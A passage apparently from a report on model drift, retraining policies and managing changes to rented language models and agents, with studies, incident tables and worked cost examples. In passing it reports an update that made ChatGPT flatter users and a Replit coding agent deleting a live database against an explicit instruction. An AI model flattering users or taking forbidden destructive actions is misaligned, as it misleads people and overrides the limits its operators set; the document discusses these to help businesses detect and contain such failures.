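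On 15 data sets with artificial faults, reproducing both changes usually gave the best estimates. With missing data, this approach's estimates of the cancellation models' accuracy were off by an average of 3.0 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for reweighting alone and 13.5 for assuming no change.

A 12-week example shows how a company could use this to rank repairs. Leest and colleagues introduced five faults into the data of a model that predicts customer cancellations, whose labels arrived after 37 days. In week 6, the most useful repair would have been correcting a changed table of payment types. Repairing a join that had failed for many users would have helped little. By week 12, the activity data were badly out of date, but refreshing them would have lowered the F1 score because the model would have found fewer of the customers who left.

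The estimates missed a sharp decline in week 8, when the share of customers leaving nearly doubled. The method can reproduce only changes visible in the inputs or the data pipeline, so, like other methods without labels, it misses changes that appear in neither. In most of the tests, it was also given information about which faults had occurred. To have this information in practice, the company must have logged whether each join succeeded, how old each table was and which software version calculated each field.

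### The possible responses

| Response | Suitable when | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the data | A feed, join or definition is broken | Earlier decisions stay wrong until someone reviews them |
| Change the decision threshold | Costs or capacity have changed and the scores still rank cases well | Fewer errors of one kind mean more of the other |
| Recalibrate | The ranking still works but the probabilities are off | It can't restore a lost ranking |
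| Retrain | P(Y\|X) has changed or new kinds of case have appeared | It needs enough correct labels |
| Roll back | A recent update made the component worse | The old version may have the flaw that the update fixed |
| Add reviewers | Alerts outnumber reviews | Hiring and training take months |
| Narrow the cases handled | The errors are concentrated in a group that staff can identify | Someone else has to handle that group |
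| Hand the work to people | The cause is unknown and errors are expensive | People are slower and also make mistakes |
| Stop | The component does more harm than having none | The company loses the whole benefit |

The insurer could combine responses by sending all travel claims to staff while it collects labels for retraining. The component's error rate on the remaining claims would be about 8.9 percent instead of 12.2 percent, but staff would have to handle 30 percent of all claims. Rolling back to an earlier version would not help, because no earlier version was trained on travel claims either.

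Even if all three scenarios occurred at once, stopping would raise the bank's monthly loss from about $4.0 million to $9 million. However, the bank's own loss is the wrong basis for deciding whether to stop a component that rejects people unfairly.

### How the cause decides the remedy

In Scenario A, fraud doubles and 2,900 alerts go unreviewed. The capacity limit accounts for about $502,000 of the monthly loss, so clearing those alerts pays if a review costs less than

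$502,000 ÷ 2,900 ≈ $173

This again assumes that the unreviewed alerts are a random share of all alerts. Clearing them is worth less if staff review the most suspicious payments first.

Retraining on newer data does not remove the limit. A better model could shorten the queue, but to reduce alerts to 15,000, it would have to raise 29 percent fewer false alarms while catching the same share of fraud. This is no easier in Scenario A than it was at launch.

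Recalibration is the right response to this cause, but on its own it would lengthen the review queue. When fraud doubles, the odds of fraud roughly double for every payment, so a payment that the component scores at 1.2 percent now has about a 2.4 percent chance of being fraudulent. That is the break-even point for flagging if each missed fraud costs $400. A bank that corrected the scores and kept the 2.4 percent threshold would flag more payments when it already can't review the ones it has. It needs more reviewers first, or a higher threshold until they arrive.

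In Scenario B, the component flags only 60 percent of fraud because criminals have changed their methods. Retraining can help here once the bank has enough labeled examples of the new fraud. If a new model restored detection to 80 percent, it would save $400,000 a month. Even if retraining cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in about eight days, so the constraint is the supply of labels rather than the budget.

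While it waits, the bank can lower the alert threshold to use its spare review capacity. The component raises only 12,950 alerts in this scenario, which leaves capacity for 2,050 more reviews. If one in ten of the extra alerts is a fraud, the bank stops 205 more frauds and saves about $64,000 a month after the cost of the false alarms. The saving will be smaller if the new frauds look so ordinary that they score far below the threshold.

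In Scenario C, only the cost of a missed fraud has changed. The bank should lower the threshold and try to recover more money after a fraud. Retraining on recent payments would produce much the same scores, because the payments have not changed.

### The Retrain-Alert-Rollback study

In November 2026, Sadeghian and colleagues tested a system that chooses between three responses by fixed rules. The system, RAR, can retrain, alert a person or roll back. It retrains only if it passes three gates:

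1. A drift detector has signalled a change.
2. At least 70 percent of the 2,700 cases in the planned training window have labels.
3. The current model's accuracy has fallen by at least 5 percentage points.

If the detector has signalled a change but the second or third gate fails, RAR alerts a person and keeps the current model.

A retrained model then goes through a two-stage trial deployment. It first handles a fifth of new cases until 300 of them have labels, then every case until another 600 have labels. RAR returns to the old model if the new one is clearly less accurate, does worse than always predicting the most common outcome, or receives corrupted inputs. To replace the old model permanently, the new one must also do somewhat better on the cases that only one of the two gets right.

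The team scored each policy by the number of correct predictions minus the cost of its responses. It measured costs in units of one wrong prediction and varied the cost of retraining. An alert cost 5 percent as much as retraining and a rollback 20 percent. Labels arrived 800 cases late.

The experiment compared RAR with six baseline policies on 13 data streams. Eight were public data on subjects such as electricity prices, flight delays and forest types, and the other five were versions of some of these with added drift or corruption. The baselines were to do nothing, to retrain every 2,700 cases, to retrain whenever a detector signalled drift, to do the same with a trial deployment, to raise alerts only, and to retrain only when the expected gain exceeded the cost.

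The team had predicted that RAR would win in general, and it didn't. When retraining cost no more than one wrong prediction, the schedule or the plain detector did best on every stream. RAR beat both of them and doing nothing on four streams, each within a limited range of retraining costs:

| Stream | Retraining cost, in wrong predictions |
|---|---|
| Forest types | 146 to 1,706 |
| Forest types with gradual drift added | 162 to 1,984 |
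| Electricity prices with abrupt drift added | 237 to 961 |
| Electricity prices with corruption, then drift | 41 to 1,013 |

Below these ranges, the retraining cost is so low that RAR loses more by holding back than it saves. Above them, doing nothing has a lower total cost. The four streams come from only two original data sets, so they provide less support than four independent streams would. The ranges also leave out the policy that compares the gain from retraining with its cost. That policy beat RAR on ten of the 13 streams when one retraining counted as 1 or 10 wrong predictions. When it counted as 1,000, RAR was clearly ahead on five streams and behind on seven.

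A company can't easily place itself in these ranges, because the study gives every error the same cost. If retraining costs the fraud-screening bank $40,000, that is as much as 100 missed frauds or 4,000 false alarms cost it. Only one of the four ranges includes 100, and all of them are below 4,000.

When Sadeghian and colleagues removed the trial deployment from RAR, which also removed the rollbacks, the score rose on 11 of the 13 streams if each retraining counted as one wrong prediction. Adding a trial to the plain detector policy also lowered the score on 11 streams, because the trial rejected many models that would have helped. A business could skip the trial if retraining costs almost nothing and one bad model does little damage. The study does not show that a bank could do the same, because it scored average results and included no errors as expensive as a missed $200,000 transfer.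 The team planned to measure how much the trial helps when a retrained model turns out bad, but did not run that test.

The speed of the response also matters, because conditions may change again before it is complete. RAR needs about 6,400 cases from the start of a change to wait for labels, retrain and complete the trial. It beat the plain detector on a stream of insect sensor data where abrupt changes were at least 25,000 cases apart. On a stream where conditions reversed every 2,253 cases, it did worse than doing nothing in 25 of 30 runs. Before buying such a system, a company can compare the usual time between changes with the time it takes to get a new model approved.

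RAR did avoid needless retraining. Before the added change began in the five altered streams, it retrained between an eighth and a third as often as the plain detector. If each retrained model must be formally validated, this reduction could make RAR more useful than it appears from the scores.

### How retraining goes wrong

A model that learns from corrupted data can keep making errors after engineers have fixed the fault, as could have happened to a lender that retrained on Equifax's wrong scores. Sadeghian and colleagues tried to show this with a corruption subtle enough to escape their data checks. RAR rolled back in 22 of 30 runs after the corruption began, but over a stream of about 539,000 cases it still made about 26,000 fewer correct predictions than the policy that simply retrained. They attribute this partly to RAR's smaller training sets. The corruption also lasted until the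 end of the stream, so a model trained on corrupted inputs suited the inputs it went on to receive. After a temporary fault like the one at Equifax, such a model would not suit the corrected inputs.

After a data fault, a company should therefore block retraining only until the data are clean. In a follow-up experiment, real drift began 500 cases after a corruption had ended. In all 30 runs, a version of RAR with a fixed waiting period of 5,000 cases was still blocked, while the version that checked the inputs was free to retrain. Accuracy over the whole stream was 67 percent for the version that checked the inputs and 62 percent for the one with the fixed wait. The team designed this stream to produce the effect, so the result shows that the problem can occur but not how often.

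Retraining can also make a model worse at handling conditions that will return. If the beverage maker retrained its system every summer on the last three months of images, the system would lose what it had learned about holiday labels just before they returned. *TRACE* (2026) points out that a retrained model can get worse on the original population even if P(Y|X) has stayed the same, for example when a hospital updates a model for new patients and still treats the old ones. The paper proposes a score, based on how much the model and the inputs have changed, for deciding whether to release the new version. In tests on artificial data and images, the score correlated strongly with the actual loss on the original population. If the company still has labelled cases from last winter, it can test the new model on them directly. It can also keep some cases from every season in the training data,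 or store the winter version and switch back to it in November.

The third danger is that the component's own decisions affect the labels. Suppose the bank retrains one month into Scenario B, when customers have reported only 600 of the 2,000 missed frauds. If the bank counts every unreported payment as legitimate, the other 1,400 frauds enter the training data with the wrong label. For the kinds of payment that the component misses, the new model would estimate the risk of fraud at only about 30 percent of its true level, so it would stay weak on those payments while getting better at catching fraud that the bank already catches.

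Waiting solves this problem if customers eventually report the fraud. It doesn't help with refused applicants or performative predictions. In those cases, a lender needs to include some randomly decided cases in its training data.

### Scheduled or triggered retraining

A company can retrain a model on fixed dates or when a test signals a problem. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compares the two policies in 3,933 simulated runs on artificial data, network traffic and LendingClub loans. Each policy was limited to 5, 10 or 20 retrainings per data stream, and the old model stayed in use while a new one was being prepared. The table shows accuracy on the artificial data after the drift began, for models that did not learn between retrainings.

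| Policy | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| When the error rate passes a threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| When ADWIN detects a change in errors | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Scheduled retraining clearly did better than triggered retraining under abrupt and gradual drift. The triggered policies did better when conditions kept switching back and forth, but that difference could be due to chance. The error threshold used 66 to 77 percent of its allowed retrainings on random fluctuations before the drift began. ADWIN retrained too rarely under gradual drift, using only 30 percent of its allowed retrainings, because slowly rising errors never produce a sharp contrast between old and new errors.

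Such triggers seem to work especially poorly on fraud data. Dasari also examined 590,000 card transactions in which 190 of 428 inputs had shifted but performance had not consistently fallen. ADWIN used its whole allowance on false alarms in 51 of 54 trial settings, because fraud is so rare that the error rate fluctuates widely.

Schedules did less well in other studies. In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) penalised each retraining as well as errors. On six of their seven data sets, ADWIN at its stricter setting had a slightly lower total penalty than a schedule tuned on earlier data. In the tests by Sadeghian and colleagues, the schedule ranked first of six policies when the penalty for retraining was low, but fifth when each retraining counted as much as 200 wrong predictions.

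Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the studies count costs. Dasari gave every policy a fixed allowance, so a policy that left part of it unused saved nothing. The other two studies credited a policy for each retraining it avoided. A schedule therefore suits a company that has already paid for a team and a fixed number of updates a year. If every update needs new labels and an expensive validation, a schedule can waste a lot of money updating a model that was still good.

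Regol and colleagues propose forecasting the benefit of retraining instead. Their method uses the performance of earlier models as they aged to predict the errors of the current model and of a possible new one, and retrains if doing so lowers the predicted total cost. It had the lowest cost on six of the seven data sets. On electricity prices, when retraining cost as much as getting 10 percent of one period's predictions wrong, it retrained 2.5 times on average. When retraining cost nine times as much, it almost never retrained, while ADWIN retrained as often as before. The method needs a record of several earlier models and their results on later data, which a company with a new component doesn't have.

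Scheduled updates will be missed if producing a new model takes longer than the interval between them. Dasari found that if retraining takes 520 cases and is scheduled every 500, every second date passes without a new model. Likewise, a bank that plans monthly updates but needs five weeks to validate each one will get a new model only every two months.

Dasari also tested models that learned a little from every case as its label arrived. With these models, none of the 54 comparisons between policies showed a difference large enough to matter, and a policy of never retraining did about as well as any other. But these were simple linear models, and every label arrived immediately. The fraud-screening bank waits weeks or months for its labels, and a model that learns from every case would also learn from faulty data for as long as the fault lasted.

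Considering an update on fixed dates, and earlier if an alarm goes off, seems a sensible compromise for a bank in this position. Dasari suggested a similar combination but did not test it. On each date, the bank can check whether the labels are complete enough, whether the data were clean throughout the training period, and whether the new model beats the old one on recent cases and on last December's.

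## Processes built on language models and agents

Unlike a bank that trains its own fraud model, a business that rents a language model often cannot choose when the model is replaced. A retailer might use a system built on a rented model to handle refund requests. The system reads the customer's message, searches the returns policy, checks the order, and approves or refuses the refund. The retailer writes the prompt, the standing instructions that go to the model with every message. But the model runs on the supplier's machines, and the supplier can change or withdraw it.

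### What can change, and who can see it

Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, notes that new model versions, edited prompts and updated documents can all alter a product's behaviour without any visible change to its code. Iyer (2026), in *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams*, adds outside tools and the memory that a long-running agent builds up. For the retailer, the possible changes look like this:

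| Part | Example of a change | Who can see it | Can the retailer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers learned in training) | The supplier puts a new model behind the same name | The supplier, and customers if it tells them | Only while the supplier still offers the old version |
| Serving software | Some requests go to wrongly configured servers | The supplier | No |
| Prompt | Someone adds a limit on the length of replies | The retailer | Yes, if it kept the old text |
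| Documents | A new returns policy appears beside the old one | Whoever maintains the documents | Yes, with dated copies |
| Connected tools | The order system starts to report prices without tax | The tool's owner | Only with the owner's help |
| Stored memory | Notes from past conversations pile up | The retailer, if it logs them | Yes, with saved copies |
| Users' requests | Customers ask about a new kind of product | The retailer | No |

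Restoring an old prompt or memory doesn't recover refunds the component has already paid. Iyer also warns that going back to an earlier release may not restore the old behaviour if the model belongs to someone else.

The requests people send to a language model can change over time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than the company had seen a year earlier.

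Several of these parts can change in the same week, so the retailer should store the model version, the prompt version, the retrieved documents and the tool outputs with every decision. Otherwise it can't tell whether a wave of wrong refunds came from a new model or an outdated policy document.

### A dispute from 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* The models are now obsolete, but the argument about the results is still instructive.

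The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52 to 10 percent between March and June. The June version put formatting marks around its code, and once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, 70 percent of the programs passed, compared with 52 percent in March. The code had improved, but any software that ran the output directly would have broken.

*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* also objected that the test of recognising prime numbers contained only primes. When the critics added composite numbers, the March version answered "prime" almost every time and the June version almost always answered "composite", so neither could do the task. The original paper now includes 500 composites and still reports a fall in accuracy from 84 to 51 percent. The results probably differ because the critics left out composites with small factors, while the paper's random composites include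 many even numbers, which the March version easily recognised as composite.

The critics concluded that the model's behaviour had changed but that there was no evidence of a loss of ability. They conceded that a change in behaviour can break a product just as thoroughly. The difference matters more for the repair, because the retailer can fix a changed format by adding a line to the prompt or making its program accept more formats, but neither will restore a lost ability.

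A result on medical exam questions was less disputed. GPT-4's score fell from 86.6 to 82.4 percent, and 12.2 percent of its answers changed. Up to about 8 percent of the answers may therefore have changed from right to wrong, and others from wrong to right.

### Faults and withdrawn updates since 2025

OpenAI's account concerns an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published two reports on faults in its service. *A postmortem of three recent issues* appeared in 2025, and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers its programming agent in March and April 2026.

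| Product | Cause | Began | Fix or rollback began | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Update that made the model flatter users | 24 April 2025 | 28 April | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Three Claude models | Wrong setting that produced stray characters | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Bug in the software that selects the next word | 25 August 2025 | 4 September | 10 |
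| Claude Code | Less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Claude Code | Bug that deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Claude Code | Prompt line that limited length | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

OpenAI noticed the problem with its update within about two days of completing the release. Before launch, the update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of trial users had liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. It did not announce the update because it expected the change to be subtle. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them rewarded the model for users' thumbs-up ratings, which are similar to the good reviews in the case of IBM's refund agent.

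The 2025 faults at Anthropic took longer to find. The routing error at first affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change on 29 August misrouted more traffic, and in the worst hour the error affected 16 percent of requests. Users had complained since early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late in the month. Its tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic's status notice *Model output quality* (2025) reported on 12 September that the company had found the causes and put remedies in place.

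These faults were in the serving software, so they would also have affected a customer that had pinned its model version. A customer could run a small test against the live service every day, but it would often miss faults that affect few requests. With 0.8 percent of requests misrouted, a daily test of 50 cases has only a one-in-three chance of including a misrouted request.

In 2026, the length limit passed several weeks of testing before Anthropic released it, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3 percent drop on one evaluation. Anthropic had deliberately reduced reasoning to make the product faster, and it reversed that change after users objected. Customers who called the models directly, instead of through Claude Code and two related products, were unaffected. Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's prompt, and to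 gradually release changes that might reduce quality.

*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes OpenAI's investigation of complaints that Codex, its programming agent, had got worse. The team found no single cause. Results were slightly weaker on some older hardware, and a bug that affected fewer than 0.25 percent of sessions made the model switch languages in mid-sentence. Users had also connected more tools over time, a change they might not have suspected as a cause.

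All these accounts come from two suppliers, which chose what to publish. The accounts show that such faults happen and can last for weeks, but a supplier that publishes nothing may have just as many.

### The same input can give different outputs

Even when nothing has changed, a language model may answer the same question differently on each run. This variation makes drift harder to measure, though it isn't drift itself. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, ran five models repeatedly on financial tasks. Database queries stayed the same from run to run, but answers that drew on retrieved documents varied in 25 to 75 percent of cases. At the least random setting, two small models were fully consistent, while one large model was only 12.5 percent consistent. Each condition had just 16 runs, and a model can give the same wrong answer every time, so these results alone are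 not enough for a buyer to choose a model.

In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) separated real changes from this noise by asking each of three OpenAI models 900 questions, 50 times per question. They counted a question as reliably changed if its pass rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance.

| Upgrade | Test | Change in average score (points) | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
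|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 → 5.5 | Hard mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 → 5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 → 5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 → 5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Every upgrade brought both gains and losses on every test. Their shares are probably higher than in most business processes, because Xu and Wu picked tests on which the models were neither always right nor always wrong.

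The 3.9-point drop in the last row shrinks to 0.04 points if the scoring ignores small deviations in format. Chen and colleagues found much the same effect in GPT-4's code three years earlier. A person reading the replies might not care, but a program that expects an exact format would fail more often.

A single run of each version is a poor way to find these changes. When Xu and Wu drew one of the 50 runs at random for each version, 175 comparisons went from right to wrong. Only 87 of these were reliable losses, and in 26 the pass rate had hardly changed. The single runs did not show the other 115 of the 202 reliable losses.

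### Testing each change

The retailer can use the same procedure for a new model, an edited prompt and a new policy document:

1. Fix the model version by its full dated name, if the supplier offers one, so that the model changes only when the retailer decides.
2. Keep a set of test cases from the process itself, including rare and expensive ones, with the correct decision for each.
3. Run the whole set at every change, several times per case if outputs vary.
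4. Compare the versions case by case and read the new failures.
5. Release the change to a small share of live cases first, and keep the old version ready.
6. Record when the supplier will withdraw the version, and start testing a successor well before.

Suppose the retailer has 500 test cases. The old version passes 470 and the new one 460, with 25 cases newly failing and 15 newly passing. The usual paired test, McNemar's, ignores the 460 cases on which the versions agree. If both versions were equally good, each of the other 40 would be as likely to go one way as the other. The test statistic is

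(25 − 15)² ÷ (25 + 15) = 2.5, which gives p ≈ 0.11

This drop isn't significant at the usual 5 percent level (an exact calculation gives a p-value of about 0.15), but that doesn't show that the new version is just as good. The 95 percent confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of about 4.5 points to a gain of 0.5. At 100,000 requests a month, that means between 4,500 more errors and 500 fewer. If the true drop is two points, the retailer will make 2,000 more errors every month.

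To detect a two-point drop four times out of five, the retailer would need about 1,600 cases, assuming the versions still disagree on 8 percent of them. Reading the 25 new failures takes much less work. If 12 of them have the right decision but a date in the wrong format, adding a line to the prompt may fix them. The retailer then has to run all 500 cases again, since the new line can break others. If three of the failures are large refunds to fraudsters, the new version may be worse even if its average is better.

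Each case also needs more than one run. Suppose 100 of the 500 cases are borderline and pass 90 percent of the time under both versions. If each version were run only once, about 18 of those cases would differ by chance, about nine changing from pass to fail and nine from fail to pass.

For the staged release, the retailer could send 5 percent of a week's requests, or about 1,170, to the new version. At the old error rate of 6 percent, it would expect 70 errors and would rarely see more than 85 by chance, while at 8 percent it would expect 93. Staff would have to check all 1,170 decisions, because customers' ratings are a poor substitute. Trial users liked the update that OpenAI later withdrew, and customers who receive refunds they aren't entitled to seldom complain.

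A written procedure also saves time. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the company Tursio moved its prompts to a new model by running a set of tests, rewriting the prompts that failed and repeating this until everything passed. It then tested its current workload and added any new failures to the set. The first move took a couple of months, and the structured method cut this to a couple of weeks.

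### Graders that change

Checking thousands of replies by hand is expensive, so many companies have another language model grade them, but that model also makes mistakes. In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) measured these mistakes at Verint, whose question-answering system handles 5.3 million chats a month. They compared several automated graders with three people who marked a sample of answers by hand. On Verint's own questions, the best grader accepted about 90 percent of the correct answers but also 37.5 percent of the wrong ones. A standard "faithfulness" score accepted 75 percent of the wrong ones.

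If the grader makes the same kinds of mistake on both versions, the retailer can correct for them:

true change = measured change ÷ (share of correct answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted)

With the figures for Verint's best grader, the divisor is 0.905 − 0.375 = 0.53, so a measured gain of 5 points means a true gain of about 9.4 points. Because the sample contained few wrong answers, the true value of the 37.5 percent figure could be anywhere from 19 to 58 percent. Casey and colleagues include this uncertainty in their comparison. The formula fails if the new version's mistakes are more convincing than the old one's, because the grader will then accept more of them.

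A change in the grader can look like a change in the component. Suppose 90 percent of the retailer's replies are correct, and a grader like Verint's reports a pass rate of about 85 percent. After an update, the grader accepts only 10 percent of wrong replies, and the reported rate falls to about 82 percent, even though the replies are the same and the grader has improved.

Updated graders can also misjudge cases that earlier versions got right. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. When the grader moved from version 2.5 to 3.0 of the Chinese model Qwen, it misjudged 22.6 percent of the cases it had previously judged correctly. In nearly all model families, one of the two prompts tested led to many more of these errors than the other.

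The retailer should therefore keep the grader on a fixed version and never change the grader and the component at the same time. When the supplier withdraws the grader, the retailer can have the old and new graders mark the same stored replies, and compare both graders' marks with those people have given to a few hundred replies.

### When the supplier withdraws a version

A fixed version is available only as long as the supplier runs it. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) reports that OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its generally available models, and Anthropic at least 60 days. OpenAI and Google can withdraw preview versions after two weeks. If the retailer's first move to a new model takes two months, as Tursio's did, it will take up all of Anthropic's minimum notice period.

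Kim searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that moved software off withdrawn models, and estimates that developers made 82 percent of these changes after the shutdown date. Of the late changes that Kim's team checked by hand, 40 percent were repairs of live products and most of the others were planned changes or code cleanup, so a late change does not always mean that the software had broken. The sample consists of public projects, many of which may have no paying customers.

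Longer notice seems to help developers make changes on time. They made 86 percent of the changes late when Anthropic gave 60 days' notice for Claude 3 Haiku, but 13 percent when OpenAI gave a year for its Assistants API. Replacing that service meant rewriting code instead of changing a model name, which may also have made developers plan ahead. But developers still made 97 percent of the changes late for one OpenAI preview model that had six months' notice.

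In about 8 percent of the changes checked by hand, the software hid the error, for example by showing an apology or an empty result. One program for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. A refund component that treated a missing reply as "refuse" would also hide the failure, so the retailer needs an alarm for failed calls as well as for bad answers.

The work of moving to a new model depends on how much the business has built around the old one. Developers typically added 6 lines of code for a simple prompt, 63 for an agent and 155 for a system that searches documents. They added nearly 700 for a model they had trained further on their own data, because that training doesn't carry over to a new model. In 94 percent of cases, the model's name was in the source code, and only 4.5 percent of the descriptions mentioned a test suite. Software that let developers switch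 between suppliers made the changes smaller, but developers were no more punctual in making them.

A simple program can compare the model names in the retailer's code with the suppliers' lists of withdrawal dates and warn of a withdrawal months ahead. The contract can also require notice, but someone has to receive it. Kim found developers who learned of a withdrawal only from an error message.

### How agents increase the exposure

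So far the retailer's component has made one decision per request. An agent takes many steps, such as looking up the order, writing to the warehouse, recalculating the amount, paying the refund and updating the customer's record. Each step uses the results of earlier ones. If an agent needs 20 steps and gets each one right 99 percent of the time, it completes about 82 percent of its tasks without an error. If an update reduces the accuracy of each step to 98 percent, it completes only about 67 percent.

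This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects itself. Agents do correct themselves, so the real loss may be smaller. But a test that counts only completed tasks will then miss early signs of trouble, as Anthropic's did in 2025. The retailer should also count retries and steps per task.

Long use brings problems that a short test won't reveal. When a Codex session grows too long for the model to read, the software has the model summarise the conversation and continue from the summary. Tibo reports that results got worse as a session accumulated more summaries. In Claude Code, the bug of March 2026 affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Once such a session resumed, the software discarded the agent's earlier reasoning at every turn, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive. Code reviews and automated tests didn't catch the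 bug, and Anthropic needed over a week to find the cause. The retailer's test set should therefore include some long, interrupted conversations.

An agent's permissions determine how large a loss can grow. Suppose a faulty update makes the refund agent approve every request. The agent receives 400 requests a day, averaging $80, so the retailer pays out up to $32,000 a day, or $96,000 if it takes three days to notice. If the payment system limits refunds to $5,000 a day, the retailer can lose at most $15,000 in those three days. Limiting only the size of each refund would not help much, because the agent could still approve every request below the limit.

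Gartner's *AI Model Updates* (2026) recommends a similar barrier for automated pricing, where the billing system blocks any sale below a minimum margin until an executive approves it. Gartner gives no data on how well this works, but the logic is sound because the barrier stops a bad decision before it takes effect, whatever the cause, while monitoring finds it only after the agent has made it.

Some actions, such as deleting data, have no natural monetary limit. Iyer cites an incident reported in July 2025, in which a Replit coding agent deleted a live database despite an explicit instruction to change nothing. An instruction in a prompt does not remove the agent's ability to carry out a forbidden action. If the agent had lacked permission to delete live data, the same mistake would have done little harm.

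*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how to use records of past tasks to work out the expected loss after a change to an agent. The method replays each task under the new rule up to the point where the agent's behaviour would first differ. If it never differs, the recorded loss still applies. If the new rule stops the agent, the loss up to that point still counts, and the business specifies the cost of the stop. If the agent would continue differently, the records may not show what happens next.

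Suppose the retailer wants a rule that rejects some refunds and lets the agent try again, or passes the request to staff. It replays 10,000 past requests (with invented results):

| What the new rule does | Requests | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 9,000 | $18,000, from the records |
| The agent stops and staff take over | 600 | $6,000, at $10 each |
| The agent tries again | 400 | Unknown, at most $200 each |

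The total lies between $24,000 and $104,000, depending on what the agent does after a rejection. The retailer could rerun those 400 requests in a test copy of its systems. It could also lower the limit per refund to $50 for second attempts, which would reduce the upper figure to $44,000. A new model may act differently at the first step of most tasks. Far fewer tasks would then fall in the first row, and the old records would be of little use.

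The method also assumes that everything outside the planned change stays the same. Zhao and colleagues point out that an undeclared change to a tool, or to the model behind a fixed name, makes past records unrepresentative. The retailer's $18,000 figure would then apply only to the agent as it was before that change.

### When an upgrade reduces the risk

Newer models are often better, which is a reason to switch even though all these faults could lead a company to keep its old model for as long as possible. The improvement may matter most for unfamiliar requests. In Verint's tests, seven of ten alternatives gave clearly more correct answers on both sets of questions than Claude 3 Haiku, the current model in the two-year-old system. The main replacement was also cheaper and faster. The old prompt worked well with the new models, and automatic tools for rewriting it brought no clear overall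 improvement.

Reverting to an earlier model can also introduce more errors than upgrading did. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* found that upgrading from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, two versions of Meta's model, lost 6.7 percent of previously correct judgements with one prompt. Reverting to Llama 3 lost 21.8 percent of the judgements that Llama 3.1 had got right. A company that rolls back at the first new failure may therefore increase its errors.

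None of these studies tested directly whether newer language models cope better with inputs that have drifted. More accurate models usually do when they are trained on tables, as TableShift found, and something similar is plausible here. The retailer can check by marking the test cases that differ from its usual business. Suppose the results are as follows:

| Requests | Old version passes | New version passes |
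|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 96% | 94.5% |
| Unfamiliar | 70% | 85% |

The new version loses 1.5 points on familiar requests and gains 15 on unfamiliar ones, so it makes fewer errors overall when more than about 9 percent of requests are unfamiliar. If the share is 5 percent now and the retailer expects 20 percent after it launches a new product line, it should keep the old version today and switch before the launch. The old version would score higher on a test set drawn only from last year's ordinary requests, even after the launch.
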